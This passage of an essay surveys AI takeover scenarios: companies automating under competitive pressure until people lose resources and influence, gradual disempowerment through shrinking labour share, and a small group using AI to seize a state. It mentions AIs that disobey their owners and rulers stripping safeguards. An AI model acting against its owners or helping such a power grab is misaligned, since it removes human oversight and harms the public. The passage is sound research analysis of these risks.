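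Critch emphasises competitive pressure. In his main story, companies automate their management because those that don't lose business. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, and regulators can't keep up. People tolerate this because goods are cheap. Eventually the companies use up resources such as farmland and drinking water, which people need and machines don't. The outcome is much the same if companies automate engineering before management, or if banks automate too.

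Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may be in front at different times, and anyone who wanders off catches up, but the group still arrives. A change of leader in AI might make just as little difference. But if each company's AI did what its owners wanted, the owners would have good reason to stop it before they ran out of water. So the story could happen only if the AIs didn't obey their owners or the owners couldn't agree to stop. Critch thinks people need to work on both problems.

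Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. About 60 percent of American economic output goes to labour. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. People might not notice that they were losing influence if they were getting richer. If their income tripled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share of output would fall from, say, 60 percent to less than 2 percent.

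Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that would slow it. People losing their jobs and influence would probably organise against AI, and some countries might adopt it much more slowly than others. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. Neither side can test its prediction yet.

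*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain it. For some time, workers might still be able to strike, voters to elect a different government and engineers to turn systems off. If they waited too long, the result could be very stable, since competition would remove any organisation that gave power back to people.

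This outcome would refute the claim that competition must produce a winner among the developers, but it would still be a catastrophe. It could also happen when developers are evenly matched, because having close rivals gives them a strong reason to hand more decisions to AI.

### A small group that takes over a state

A few people might use AI to seize a country that already has the most advanced AI. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* warns that whoever controls the most advanced systems might be able to take over whole economies, armies and governments. AI could replace the soldiers, police and officials that dictators have always needed, so the group might need far fewer supporters.

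Hadshar reports that some researchers worry mainly that the head of an AI company will try to seize power, and others that a head of state will. A chief executive might make the company's AI obey him personally, but he would still have to overcome the government's army. A head of state already commands the army but might need a company's help to get the AI.

A small group might not need a coup to take control. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a United States in which elections continue and people vote for whichever candidate promises them the most money, while a few very rich people decide the country's foreign policy and investments and shape what everyone else hears and believes. In one version, such a group comes to dominate the US and eventually the world.

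Such a regime could last a long time. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* argues that AI could make states more stable and totalitarian than any before them, because rulers would need people less. Before the group had secured its power, other companies with nearly equal AI could help the government resist it. Developers could also train AIs to refuse to help with a coup, and Hadshar favours disclosing publicly who is using which AI capabilities and with how much compute. But 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that people in authority might remove safeguards that got in their way.

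A takeover might give the country the coordination it had lacked. As Davidson suggested, a small group in control of the government and economy could block any trade that helped other countries catch up. The group could also put all the country's resources into growth or weapons.

A coup in the US might drive away allies such as Europe and Japan. The new rulers would then have better control over a much smaller bloc, which would probably produce well under the half of world output they would need to outgrow everyone else. They would also still face other countries' nuclear weapons.

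A successful takeover would therefore change who wins, and could give the country a decisive advantage where a democracy would have lost its lead. That advantage would not be guaranteed, and a failed takeover could leave the country in internal conflict while its rivals caught up.
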